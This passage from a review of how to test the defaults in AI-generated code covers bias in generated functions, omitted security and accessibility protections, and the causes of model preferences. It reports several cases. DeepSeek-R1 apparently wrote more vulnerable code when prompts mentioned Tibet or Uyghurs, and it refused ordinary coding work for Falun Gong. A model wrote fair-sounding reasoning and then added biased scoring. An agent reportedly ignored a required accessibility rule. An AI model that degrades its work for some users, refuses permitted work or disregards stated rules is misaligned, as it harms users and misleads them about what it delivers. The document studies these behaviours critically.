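A model that leaves out sensitive attributes 80% of the time and always favours one group the rest of the time scores 0.8 out of 1. A tester should report the omissions and the preference separately, because a model with a high score can still consistently favour one group when it includes those attributes.

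In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Tang and Storer provide the clearest evidence on how much the prompt matters. They asked models for functions that assess credit risk, predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year or predict whether a defendant will reoffend. For each prompt and dataset, they generated 100 functions and ran them on records from well-known public datasets. They counted a function as biased if changing the attribute being tested altered the result for more than 10% of people.

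When the prompt required GPT-4o to use every attribute in the credit dataset, 62% of its functions were biased by sex. This rate is weak evidence of the model's default behavior, because the prompt required it to use sex. When GPT-4o could choose which attributes to use, the rate fell to 21%. The table shows the results for prompts that let the model choose.

| Task and attribute | Gemini: chooses from a list | GPT-4o: chooses from a list | GPT-4o: first suggests what it needs | GPT-4o: told the attribute is protected |
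|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, sex | 32% | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Income, sex | 84% | 78% | 36% | 0% |
| Income, age | 100% | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| Income, race | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Reoffending, sex | 69% | 74% | 58% | 0% |
| Reoffending, race | 20% | 7% | 80% | 0% |

Both models often used age and sex to predict income and almost never used race. But GPT-4o's rate of using race in the reoffending task rose from 7% to 80% when it was first asked to suggest attributes. Each type of prompt had only one wording, so it is hard to know how much the rates depend on that wording.

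The result also depends on the 10% threshold. The function would count as biased in the training example, where one of four employees was affected, but it would pass in a company where only 5% of employees were strong performers in their first year. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no theory determines the right threshold, so it would be better to also report the share of people affected.

Their results on step-by-step prompts differ from Solar's. Asking GPT-4o which attributes it needed and which it should avoid lowered the rate for sex in the income task from 78% to 5%, but the rate for age fell only to 89%. Adding worked examples of unbiased functions to the prompt lowered the rate for age to 6%. The better result could be because GPT-4o is more capable than the models tested with Solar, or because the instruction was more specific than a general appeal to fairness.

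### Does reasoning reduce bias?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, tested nine open-weight models, including three sizes of Qwen3, with and without this step. They found that reasoning lowered the average share of biased programs on the FairCoder tasks from 64% to 40%.

This result is less encouraging than it looks. A program searched each response for rules that add or subtract points for a sensitive attribute, and counted the response as unbiased if it found none. Broken or incomplete code may contain no such rule, so it could count as unbiased too. The researchers did not run the programs, but they did measure code quality with PyLint, a tool that looks for errors and poor style. Grouping their results by the change in quality gives these averages:

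| Models | Biased without reasoning | Biased with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose quality score fell by 24% to 70% | 68% | 21% |
| Five whose quality score fell by no more than about 6%, or rose | 61% | 56% |

Most of the improvement came from models that also wrote much worse code. Qwen3-32B's bias rate, for example, fell from 56% to 7% while its quality score fell from 0.83 to 0.47. Reasoning may still have helped, but the evidence would be stronger if the researchers had counted only programs that ran, as in the Solar tests.

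Sensible reasoning did not guarantee unbiased code. In one example, a model wrote that it should be cautious about bias and then gave applicants an extra point for being male or belonging to a minority. Bias was most common in the medical tasks, at 81% without reasoning and 54% with it.

In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) changed the description of the user asking for code, rather than the person the code evaluates. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B with 18 user descriptions that varied nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, code quality differed measurably between descriptions. Up to 65% of responses referred to the user's demographics, although the tasks were purely technical. Differences by experience are not necessarily a fault, since a beginner may want simpler code, but nationality and gender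 should make no difference. A model could pass this test and still write functions that discriminate, so the two tests complement each other.

### Relevant attributes and hidden substitutes

A changed output is not always unfair. A function that decides when to offer cancer screening may need to use age and sex, and ignoring them could harm patients. Du and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using only treatments they consider gender-neutral. Their benchmark treats age as sensitive in hiring but as ordinary information in medicine.

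The purpose of the function matters too. Age and sex are correlated with income in census data, so they may help to predict it. Using the same function to set someone's salary would be much harder to defend. The swap test does little to distinguish between such cases. When Chen and colleagues treated every attribute in the credit data as protected, 90% of GPT-4o's functions were "biased" by the length of the loan, which lenders ordinarily consider. Before running the test, the tester has to decide which attributes are relevant and explain why.

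Code that leaves out a protected attribute can still be unfair. GPT-4o's rates of 0% came from functions that tended to avoid the protected attribute entirely, but other information can act as a substitute for it. Suppose the training function ignores sex but rejects anyone with a career gap of more than six months. If 30 of 100 otherwise qualified women and 10 of 100 otherwise qualified men have had such a gap (invented numbers), the function accepts 70% of the women and 90% of the men. The swap test doesn't detect this difference, because changing a person's sex leaves the career gap as it was.

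To find this kind of bias, a tester can run the function on a realistic population and compare acceptance rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a rate below 80% of the reference group's is a sign of possible indirect discrimination. Here the ratio is 70 to 90, or 78%, so the function would need a closer look. The swap test alone would not have revealed this gap, which may have a good explanation.

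Rabbi and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses such substitutes, and they also list bias against combinations of attributes, such as older women, as a limitation. However, if the test people cover every combination, changing one attribute at a time will still flag a function that is biased against older women, because an older woman and an otherwise identical older man will get different results. The test would report bias by sex and by age without showing that only older women were affected.

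### Names, addresses and gender fields

In all of these tests, the prompt lists personal attributes or asks for a judgement about people. Asking for a sign-up form would better test what a model assumes when the prompt doesn't raise the subject, but no published study appears to measure how often models write forms with restrictive name, address or gender fields. The Copilot probe is anecdotal and concerns an early product.

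A tester could give a model open prompts such as "Create a sign-up page for a public library" and check the resulting forms against a varied set of people. The set would include someone with a single name, someone whose name contains an apostrophe or non-Latin letters, someone who is neither male nor female, and someone from Hong Kong, which has no postcodes. The main result would be the share of forms that each person could complete accurately.

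The tester should also record whether the form asks for gender at all. A library rarely needs it, so omitting the question may be better than adding more options. The tester should repeat the prompt in several languages and specify different countries, because a form that requires a US state and ZIP code may suit a library in Ohio but not one that serves users worldwide.

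## Testing security and accessibility when the request does not mention them

Suppose a user asks for a login page without saying what should happen after a failed login, and the model writes one that allows unlimited password attempts. The missing protection is also a default choice, so "none" belongs on the tester's list of options. This omission is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any line of code and the page works normally for honest users.

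### Comparing unrequested and requested protection

1. Write a request that describes the features and does not mention the protection.
2. Before looking at any code, set a check with a clear pass condition. For example, after 20 wrong passwords in a row, the program must refuse or delay the next attempt.
3. Run the generated program and apply the check.
4. Repeat the test with one added sentence that requests the protection.
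5. Compare the two pass rates.

*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) is a good model for this design. It used Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and pairs of prompts that were identical except that one ended with a security section. Every run started in a fresh session, and nobody edited the code afterwards.

If *p<sub>u</sub>* is the pass rate without the request and *p<sub>r</sub>* is the rate with it, the failures without the request split into two parts:

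$$1-p_u=(p_r-p_u)+(1-p_r)$$

Suppose that 10% of a model's programs limit login attempts when the prompt doesn't mention it, and 90% do when the user requests it (invented numbers). The 80-point difference reflects low priority, because the model can write the protection but doesn't add it unasked. The 10% of programs that lack the protection even on request may reflect a lack of skill. "Priority" here describes only what the model does, which could come from a reasonable guess that the user handles the protection elsewhere.

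The meaning of a failure depends on how specific the request is. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) uses a general reminder to follow good security practice, a version that has the agent identify the relevant kinds of weakness itself, and an "oracle" version that lists them. If a model fails with the general reminder but succeeds with the oracle, it can write the protection but did not work out that the task needed it.

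The tester also has to check that the program works, because a broken program can be hard to attack. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used tasks from *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark that runs both functional tests and real attacks against generated server programs. Among the programs that worked, 86% resisted every attack when the prompt included detailed security requirements, and 65% did when it had no security reminder. But the number of programs that both worked and resisted every attack was almost the same, at 18 of 28 with the requirements and 17 of 28 without.

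Asking for security can also change other choices. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) compares 400 web applications that two agents built with and without security requirements in the prompt. It attributes the added exposure to the agents' choice of libraries, so a tester should record the dependencies of both versions.

### An example: storing passwords

A website should store a hash of each password, not the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. At login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored value. An attacker who steals the hashes can still hash one guess after another and look for a match.

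These two Python fragments differ greatly in how much they slow that attacker down:

```python
# Fast hash, no salt
stored = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()

# Slow hash with a salt
salt = os.urandom(16)
stored = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password.encode(), salt, 600_000)
```

The second uses PBKDF2, which repeats the hashing step 600,000 times. The salt, a random value for each user that the site stores next to the hash, forces the attacker to repeat the work for every account.

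Suppose the attacker can compute 10 billion SHA-256 hashes a second and has a list of 1 billion likely passwords. The attacker can test the whole list against every account in a tenth of a second if the passwords were hashed with the first fragment. If they were hashed with the second, and each repetition takes as long as one plain hash, testing the list takes about 17 hours per account, or almost two years for 1,000 accounts.

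Both versions let users log in normally, so a functional test can't distinguish them. The tester has to inspect the code or the stored values, including the number of repetitions. *Password Security and Storage* gives a 2026 minimum of 600,000 repetitions for PBKDF2 with SHA-256, or 210,000 with SHA-512.

A tester can ask for "a registration and login page", then for a secure one, and finally for a slow, salted hash by name. If the model switches from plain SHA-256 to such a hash only at the last prompt, it can store passwords properly but does not do so by default.

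Recent findings on password hashing differ. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that models avoided the obsolete hash MD5 but often used plain SHA-256 for passwords, and some code did not hash them at all. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026), models scored near the top, while the human-written answers scored at the bottom. The human example reproduced in that paper is an old, popular answer that uses a fast hash. As with outdated interfaces, current guidance is a better standard for judging model code than typical human code.

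### What Claude Code and Codex protected unasked

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, gave both agents six development tasks in sequence:

- user registration and login
- file uploads and downloads
- search
- administrator functions
- signed messages from another service, and sharing between users
- configuration for public release

They used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 on a FastAPI project and a Next.js project. Each agent completed the sequence three times per project, for a total of 12 sessions. The researchers then ran 33 exploit tests on each finished application. Twenty-five of these covered stated requirements, such as rejecting files that were not CSV or JSON. Only the other eight measured unrequested protection:

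| Unrequested protection | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reveal which accounts exist | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Blocks file names that reach outside the upload folder | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Handles a negative page number | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Rejects a one-character password | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Slows down repeated failed logins | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Sends security headers (three tests) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

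Security headers are instructions to the browser, for example not to display the page inside another website. Claude Code scored 41.7% overall on these eight tests and Codex scored 39.6%, a difference of one result in one session. Counting the three headers as a single decision would raise the scores to about 56% and 53%.

With six sessions per agent, the Wilson interval for a result of zero still extends to 39%. Ong and Vikati also point out that many companies limit login attempts outside the application, for example through Cloudflare. Accepting weak passwords is harder to defend. In most sessions, the agents hashed passwords carefully but accepted the single letter "a" as a password.

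Claude Code always used bcrypt, a slow hash that adds its own salt. Codex used scrypt, another slow hash, in JavaScript and PBKDF2 in Python. Its Python code repeated SHA-256 210,000 times, a number labeled "OWASP-recommended" in a comment. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends that number for SHA-512 and about three times as many repetitions for SHA-256, so Codex seems to have used the SHA-512 figure by mistake. Its code is still far safer than a single fast hash.

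Ong and Vikati contradict themselves about whether Codex's PBKDF2 code passed their password test. They attribute Codex's lower FastAPI score (92%, against Claude Code's 96%) partly to the format of its hashes, but later write that the code passes. One test accounts for the whole gap, and if Codex had passed it in all three FastAPI sessions, its average on stated requirements would have been 85.3% instead of 83.3%, just above Claude Code's 84.7%.

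The framework affected the scores much more than the agent did. On Next.js, the scores for stated requirements fell to 73% for Claude Code and 75% for Codex. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the drop to protections that FastAPI provides and Next.js does not. A tester who used only FastAPI might credit the agents with protections that came from the framework.

Automatic code scanners reported no problems in any session, although neither agent limited login attempts and both left a full description of the application's interface open to the public. These scanners mostly look for suspicious code, so they tend to miss protections that are absent. The researchers did not repeat the sessions with explicit requests for the missing protections, so it is unclear whether the agents lacked the skill to add them or gave them low priority.

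### When the user asks for security

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison independently in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*. They asked five coding assistants to build a small website with a login, using Flask, a Python web framework. The assistants were Google Antigravity, Cursor, Codex with GPT-5.3, and GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Sonnet 4.6. The second prompt added only the word "secure" to the first. The third also included a summary of login guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

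The table shows how many of the five assistants included each protection.

| Protection | Basic prompt | "Secure" added | NIST guidelines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow password hash | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Lock the account after failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| End the session after inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Block requests forged by other websites | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tell browsers not to display the page inside another site | 0 | 1 | 2 |

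Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 switched from a fast SHA hash to PBKDF2 when the prompt included "secure", so it had the skill to store passwords properly. The word "secure" led only Copilot with Sonnet 4.6 to add account lockouts, but four assistants added them when the guidelines mentioned limiting failed attempts. This suggests that priority, not skill, explains most of the missing lockouts. The last row is less informative about skill because the guidelines did not mention the protection it covers.

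The evidence is thin, since the paper mentions no repeated runs and each count covers only five assistants. The basic prompt asked for "production-ready" code but also for something "simple and straightforward", which may have discouraged extra protections. Singh and colleagues conclude that a further round of self-review is "strictly required" for comprehensive security. Their results show that self-review helped, but they don't show that it is necessary. The paper also cites an older study of Copilot code in GitHub projects, which is now mainly of historical interest because Copilot has changed so much.

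*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) has much more data on recent models. When a sentence asking for secure code was added to each of 450 tasks, the share of working and secure solutions rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained less. Most solutions were still insecure, which the paper takes as a sign that models lack security knowledge. But the added sentence did not name a specific weakness, so a more specific request could prevent some of the failures.

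Even detailed requests seem to reduce flaws only slightly in *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which used 150 cryptography tasks, each written in three versions. Across seven models, 76.9% of programs had at least one flaw when the prompt encouraged a mistake, 74.2% when it did not mention security, and 71.7% when it required good practice.

These rates count any flaw, but each set of prompts targeted a specific one. Manolov and colleagues report that models often avoided the flaw the prompt warned about but left others in the code. A tester who wants to measure the effect of requesting a protection should check for that protection separately. GPT-4o produced the flaw counts, and the researchers checked only 210 of the 15,750 programs by hand, with a kappa of 0.77.

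### Accessibility

An accessible website works for people with disabilities, including those who use a keyboard instead of a mouse and those who use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud. The usual standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), often at the middle level, AA.

*LLM biased against accessible code (Claude Code issue #56079)* relays a user's complaint that Claude Code treats accessibility fixes as optional, even though the project's rules require at least WCAG 2.2 AA. If the complaint is accurate, the agent failed to follow a stated requirement, which is worse than omitting something nobody mentioned.

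This is a single report with no counts. Part of its evidence is Claude's explanation that it treats such fixes as trade-offs, but a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any behaviour a user describes. The evidence also does not establish the post's claim that the behaviour was "a conscious choice", since the agent may have lost track of the rule during a long session.

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* measures the broader problem. Eight models each built 32 web pages or components five times from prompts that did not mention accessibility, for 1,280 results. Microsoft then repeated the test with two sets of instructions and with a skill, a package of detailed guidance that also had the model review its work.

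| Guidance | Results that passed every check |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Minimal instructions | 37% |
| Basic instructions | 60% |
| Skill, first answer | 82% |
| Skill, after review | 86% |

Without guidance, 88% of the results failed. Basic instructions reduced the failure rate to 40% and the skill reduced it to about 14%, so most of the failures were avoidable. Some of the improvement may come from knowledge that the guidance supplied, especially in the skill, so not all of it shows that the models gave these requirements low priority.

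Without guidance, the best model, GPT-5.4 Mini, passed in 25% of cases, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 3%. A result failed if it missed a single check, so a failing page was not necessarily unusable. Low contrast between text and background made up 89% of the WCAG failures that the automatic scanner found. In one test of a group of checkboxes, 28 of 40 results had no accessible label for the group, so someone using a screen reader might hear the options without the question.

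Automatic checks detect only some accessibility problems, as Microsoft acknowledges. The test also ran through GitHub Copilot's development kit, not Claude Code, so it can't confirm the complaint. A direct test would put the WCAG rule in a project's instruction file and request ordinary features from Claude Code, then repeat the requests with the rule in the prompt. A higher pass rate in the second round would suggest that the agent gives too little weight to the file.

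### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek-R1

Irrelevant context can also change how secure the code is. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, including one with no addition, for 30,250 responses per model.

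In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no added phrase. The share rose to 27.2% when the system prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

Each combination had 250 responses. If the baseline had the same number and all responses were independent, the 95% interval for the increase would be about 1 to 16 points. A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons would widen it to −5 to 21, so this example alone is not convincing. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Pooling results over many combinations could give much stronger evidence, but the post does not include the pooled rates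 or their intervals.

A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sampled responses. If the judge's input included the political words, for instance in code comments, they might have affected its scores as well. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, which further complicates the comparison.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. In the example they describe, anyone could open the administration page without logging in, and 35% of the versions hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. A football fan club's website had less serious flaws, but the post gives no comparable percentage.

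CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products and advertises them on the same page as the post, so it benefits from concern about insecure AI code. It does not name the two Western models it used for comparison or give their rates when the political phrases were added. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) describes the findings but does not test them, and no independent replication appears to have been published. Anyone with enough computing power could attempt one, because DeepSeek-R1's weights are public and the post lists most of the added phrases, but they would have to get the 50 coding tasks from CrowdStrike or write new ones.

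## Finding where a default comes from and whether it reflects a value

Counting a model's choices does not explain them, and anyone who wants to predict or criticise a default needs to know its cause. A default that comes from the harness may disappear with the next software update, while one that comes from training may last as long as the model does. The table lists the six causes people usually propose, each with a comparison that would isolate it by changing only that cause.

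| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Evidence for code so far |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the training data | Retrain a model with the mix of options changed; counts in an open corpus are a cheaper first step | Correlation only |
| Post-training | The base model (the model before post-training) and each later version on the same prompts | Direct comparisons, but not of libraries or services |
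| Harness | One model in two harnesses, with a rerun in each | Direct comparisons for cloud services and AI providers |
| The user's repository | Two copies of a project that differ in one file or dependency | Mostly comparisons of different projects |
| Language of the prompt | The same prompt in translation, with the same model, harness and project | One direct comparison, of English and Chinese |
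| Real differences in quality | Request each option by name and test the results | Good for programming languages, thin for libraries and services |

A default can have several causes at once. A library may be common in public code, post-training may turn a moderate preference for it into a nearly constant one, and a harness may add instructions that favour it further. Evidence for one cause does not rule out the others.

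### Frequency in the training data

The usual explanation for a default is that the option is common in the code the model learned from. Checking this requires a model whose training data is public. The tester also has to count how often each option appears in contexts that resemble the prompt, because a count of every pandas import would mix data-analysis notebooks with web servers.

Even a pure echo of the corpus need not match its proportions. Suppose that a model at temperature 1 picks options *a* and *b* in the same ratio as their counts, *c<sub>a</sub>* and *c<sub>b</sub>*. At temperature *T*, the ratio becomes

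$$\frac{p_a}{p_b}=\left(\frac{c_a}{c_b}\right)^{1/T}$$

If pandas and polars are the only options and pandas is nine times as common in the training corpus, a model that has learned those frequencies picks pandas 90% of the time at temperature 1 and about 99% of the time at temperature 0.5. A pick rate well above the corpus share is therefore not a sign that somebody promoted the option.

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compares corpus counts with model behaviour outside programming, using OLMo, a family of models with a public training corpus. It reports that the models' judgments of how popular something is follow its count in the corpus more closely than its popularity on Wikipedia. The same method would suit libraries, though judging an option to be popular is not the same as choosing it.

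In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took 16,899 one-line Java bugs and their fixes, and checked whether the buggy and fixed versions each appeared in Stack-v2, a 68-terabyte public collection of code. They then tested five open models trained at least partly on that collection.

To search the collection quickly, they indexed it in consecutive 50-character pieces. Any stretch of 99 characters must contain one whole piece, so they extended shorter lines with surrounding code. A match may then cover only about half of the line, where the bug and the fix could be identical.

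The collection contained neither version for 67% of the pairs. When the models continued the code, they reproduced the bug far more often than the fix, especially when the collection contained the bug. Having the fix in the collection helped only slightly.

This is still a correlation. Bugs that appear in many projects may be the lines that look most natural in their context, so a model might write them without having seen them in training. A causal test has to change the training data. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to do this. Researchers take a saved version of a model from partway through training, alter the next batches of documents, repeat the training on them in the original order, and compare the result with the original model.

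To test a default library, a tester could rewrite half of the pandas programs in those batches to use polars, then count how often the model imports each library. No published study appears to have done this for a default library or service. Frequency is a plausible cause of these defaults, but the evidence for it is still correlational.

### Post-training

Comparing a base model with its later versions shows what post-training changed. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) compares five code models, including CodeLlama-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

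Their main prompts contain a short function under a label such as "language: python", followed by the same label again. The researchers then measured the probabilities for the next token. The score for a prompt is

$$\Delta=P_{\text{target}}-P_{\text{Python}}$$

where each *P* is the total probability of a small set of tokens typical of that language, such as `def` for Python or `fn` for Rust. The target language was Rust, C# or PHP. The researchers then subtracted the score for the Python prompt from the score for the matching target prompt. This difference, called the separation, can be at most 2.

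The instruction-tuned version had the larger separation in all 15 combinations of model and target language, by 12% on average. Kumar and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens the language preference, but the prompts name the language, so a larger separation may only mean that the tuned model follows the label more closely.

They also tried ten instructions without a label. The scores leaned toward Python in 12 of the 15 combinations, and the three exceptions all had PHP as the target. This is better evidence of a default, but the paper gives only one score per combination rather than scores from before and after tuning, so it is unknown how tuning affected the unlabelled default.

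The size of the preference also depended heavily on the test. The average separation in the base models was about 1.6 on the labelled prompts and about 0.01 on ordinary code, where the next token rarely reveals the language. Kumar and colleagues describe the effect without labels as 10 to 100 times smaller than the separation. That fits CodeLlama, at about −0.01 for Rust, but not Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, at about −0.39.

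The researchers mainly tested whether a small group of components inside each model produces the preference. When their search could keep 12 components, it found a group that outperformed random groups of the same size in 1 of 15 base-model combinations. When it could keep 40, it found one in 6 of 15. A tester should therefore be cautious about any claim to have found where in a model a default comes from. Even a clear result would not explain why training produced the preference.

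Post-training can also make answers less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family, and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. Three of the 15 tasks involved code.

The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two other models, and this stage removed 62% of the base model's variety. After the corresponding stage, the Instruct version, whose examples came from more sources, had 38% less variety than the base model. Further training with pairs of better and worse answers removed another 4 percentage points from the Think version and 23 from the Instruct version. Versions that skipped both stages and learned only from automatic rewards kept 93% of the base model's variety.

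On MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python problems, only 38% of the lost variety came from correct programs becoming more alike, and the rest came from models making fewer mistakes. The comparison of training data is imperfect because the Instruct version started from an early Think version.

These results make it plausible that post-training turns a common choice into an almost universal one. They do not show this for libraries, because the researchers compared the meaning of whole answers. The Olmo 3 versions are public, so a tester could give each one the same unfinished programs and count how often it imports each library. Unfinished programs work better than instructions, which base models often fail to follow.

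### Harness, repository and quality

Changing the harness can change a default considerably. *The Quiet Bundling* reported a 72-point gap between Claude Code and the bare API. Comparing harnesses also requires rerunning each one, because some answers will differ by chance.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent, then repeated the runs unchanged. Switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as repeating a run did. However, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 percentage points with one model and led by 14 with another. Liu and Han measured task completion, so their finding does not contradict the gap described above, which concerned the choice of an AI company's development kit.

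*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment with three models and three harnesses in which changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. A tester who runs each model in a different harness could therefore blame the wrong model. The paper distinguishes the inner harness, the product's own code and instructions, from the outer harness, the settings and context files that users add. A default that disappears when the tester deletes a context file comes from the outer harness, and the agent's maker may not have caused it.

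*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) tests whether four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3, reuse functions that a project already contains. It runs each model in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, which can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. The same design would work for studying the choice between an existing library and custom code.

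Web search is a less obvious part of the harness. In *Claude Code's Search Stack*, Ong examined a copy of Claude Code's source code and found that a recommendation can come from the model's memory, a web search, a page the agent fetched, or an outside tool such as a browser. He proposes switching these sources on and off while keeping the prompt constant. If a tool's pick rate rises only when search is available, current web pages are a better explanation than the training data. Ong did not run this test, and the code cannot show how often Claude Code uses each of these sources.

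The cleanest way to test whether a default comes from the repository is to copy a project and change one thing. One copy might list Amazon's storage library among its dependencies, and the other might list an equivalent library from Google. If the agent sends email through Amazon in the first copy and through Google in the second, the existing dependency caused the difference. Comparing a JavaScript project with a Python one changes too many things at once to isolate the cause.

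Quality is harder to separate from the other causes, because a model may write better code with a popular library as a result of having seen more examples of it. A tester can check whether the library itself is better by having experienced programmers also write solutions with each library. If their solutions work equally well but the model's do not, the advantage comes from the model's familiarity with the library. That could still be a good reason for the model to choose it.

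### The same questions in English and Chinese

In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) changed the language of the prompt and kept the rest of each agent's setup the same. They compared Claude Sonnet 5 with two models from Beijing companies, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Each model answered 60 questions, such as "i need to send sms verification codes. what service should i use", in English and in Chinese.

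The questions covered 12 kinds of service, each with a serious Chinese alternative. None named a company or mentioned China, though one hosting question mentioned "expanding to Asia". Each question applied to at least two of the study's five projects, and the researchers ran everything twice on July 25, 2026. Of the 1,860 responses, 42 contained no recommendation. All requests came from US internet addresses.

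In English, Western tools received about 96% of the picks from all three models. Any two models had the same top pick for the same question and project 59% to 63% of the time, and Kimi K3 agreed with Claude about as often as with GLM-5.2.

In Chinese, the Western share fell to between 63% and 76%. The models mostly added Chinese services alongside Western ones, often with separate advice for users inside and outside China.

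| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks that went to China-domestic companies, English | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Picks that went to China-domestic companies, Chinese | 19.8% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| Chinese answers with separate advice by market | 28.2% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| Top pick changed with the language | 30.4% | 47.2% | 60.9% |
| Top pick changed between identical runs | 20.7% | 29.6% | 34.9% |

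The last two rows show why reruns matter. Claude's top pick changed in 30.4% of cases when the language changed, but it would probably have changed in about 21% of cases anyway.

The "China-domestic" category leaves out companies founded in China that also sell widely abroad, such as DeepSeek, the live-video company Agora and the maker of the database TiDB. Ong and Vikati write that pick rates for these companies hardly change between languages. That is true of TiDB, which all three models picked in all 48 responses to two specialised database questions, but not of DeepSeek. When asked which AI model to build on, Kimi K3 picked DeepSeek in at most 7% of English answers and 80% of Chinese ones. The table therefore understates the shift toward Chinese companies.

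The shift was largest where Western services have practical problems in China. Chinese companies received 54% to 56% of the picks for text messages and notifications, but none for search. Kimi K3 wrote in one Chinese answer that users in China can reach and pay for DeepSeek directly, while Claude and OpenAI are harder to use there. The models seem to have used the language as a clue to where the users were.

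This makes it hard to call the change a bias, since a service that does not work for the user is a poor choice. A researcher could separate the effects of language and location by adding a Chinese prompt that places the users in Canada and an English prompt that places them in mainland China.

The study narrows down some causes more than others:

- Language changed the choices. Each agent kept its own model, harness and projects in both languages, and for all three the change was larger than the difference between identical runs.
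- A maker's nationality alone did not determine the choices, since the two Chinese models picked almost entirely Western tools in English.
- The English agreement between the models could come from similar training data, from similar post-training or from the five projects, which all three agents shared.
- Differences between the agents could come from the model or the harness, because each model ran in its maker's own: Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Kimi K3 in Kimi Code and GLM-5.2 in ZCode. Claude Code and ZCode also had web tools, while Kimi Code had none.

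The harness problem is most serious for the question about which AI model to build on. Claude Code picked Anthropic in all 60 answers. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never picked their own makers in English, but did so in 57% and 48% of Chinese answers. One of Claude's Chinese answers began, in translation, "If this feature is built with Claude", although the user had not mentioned Claude. An instruction in the harness could explain this. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that running all three models in one neutral harness would be a fair test.

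They also checked whether the Chinese models might have learned their choices from Claude's answers. They used 48 combinations of prompt and project for which Claude and Codex had earlier picked different tools. Kimi K3 matched Claude 22 times and Codex 18 times, while GLM-5.2 matched Claude 11 times and Codex 14 times. They found no sign that either model had learned its choices from Claude, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

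### Three readings of a default

People who agree on what causes a default may still disagree about what it reveals about the model. One reading is that the model is only continuing text in a statistically likely way, and nobody has to want the result. This reading explains why translating a question can change the answer, and why models from different makers often agree. For example, the eight models that Twist and colleagues tested used Python libraries in very similar proportions.

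This reading's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. It becomes testable if the tester first counts how often each option appears in the training corpus, then predicts how often the model will pick each one, and only then runs the prompts.

Another reading is that the model has a stable preference, meaning a tendency that persists when the wording, setting and arguments change, whether or not the model has feelings about the option. The best evidence for this is that Claude Code chose the same option 60 times out of 60, across two languages and five projects, and did not switch in *The Quiet Bundling* when the prompt described a competitor as better. But the model on its own behaved differently, so this is better evidence of a stable preference in the product than in the model.

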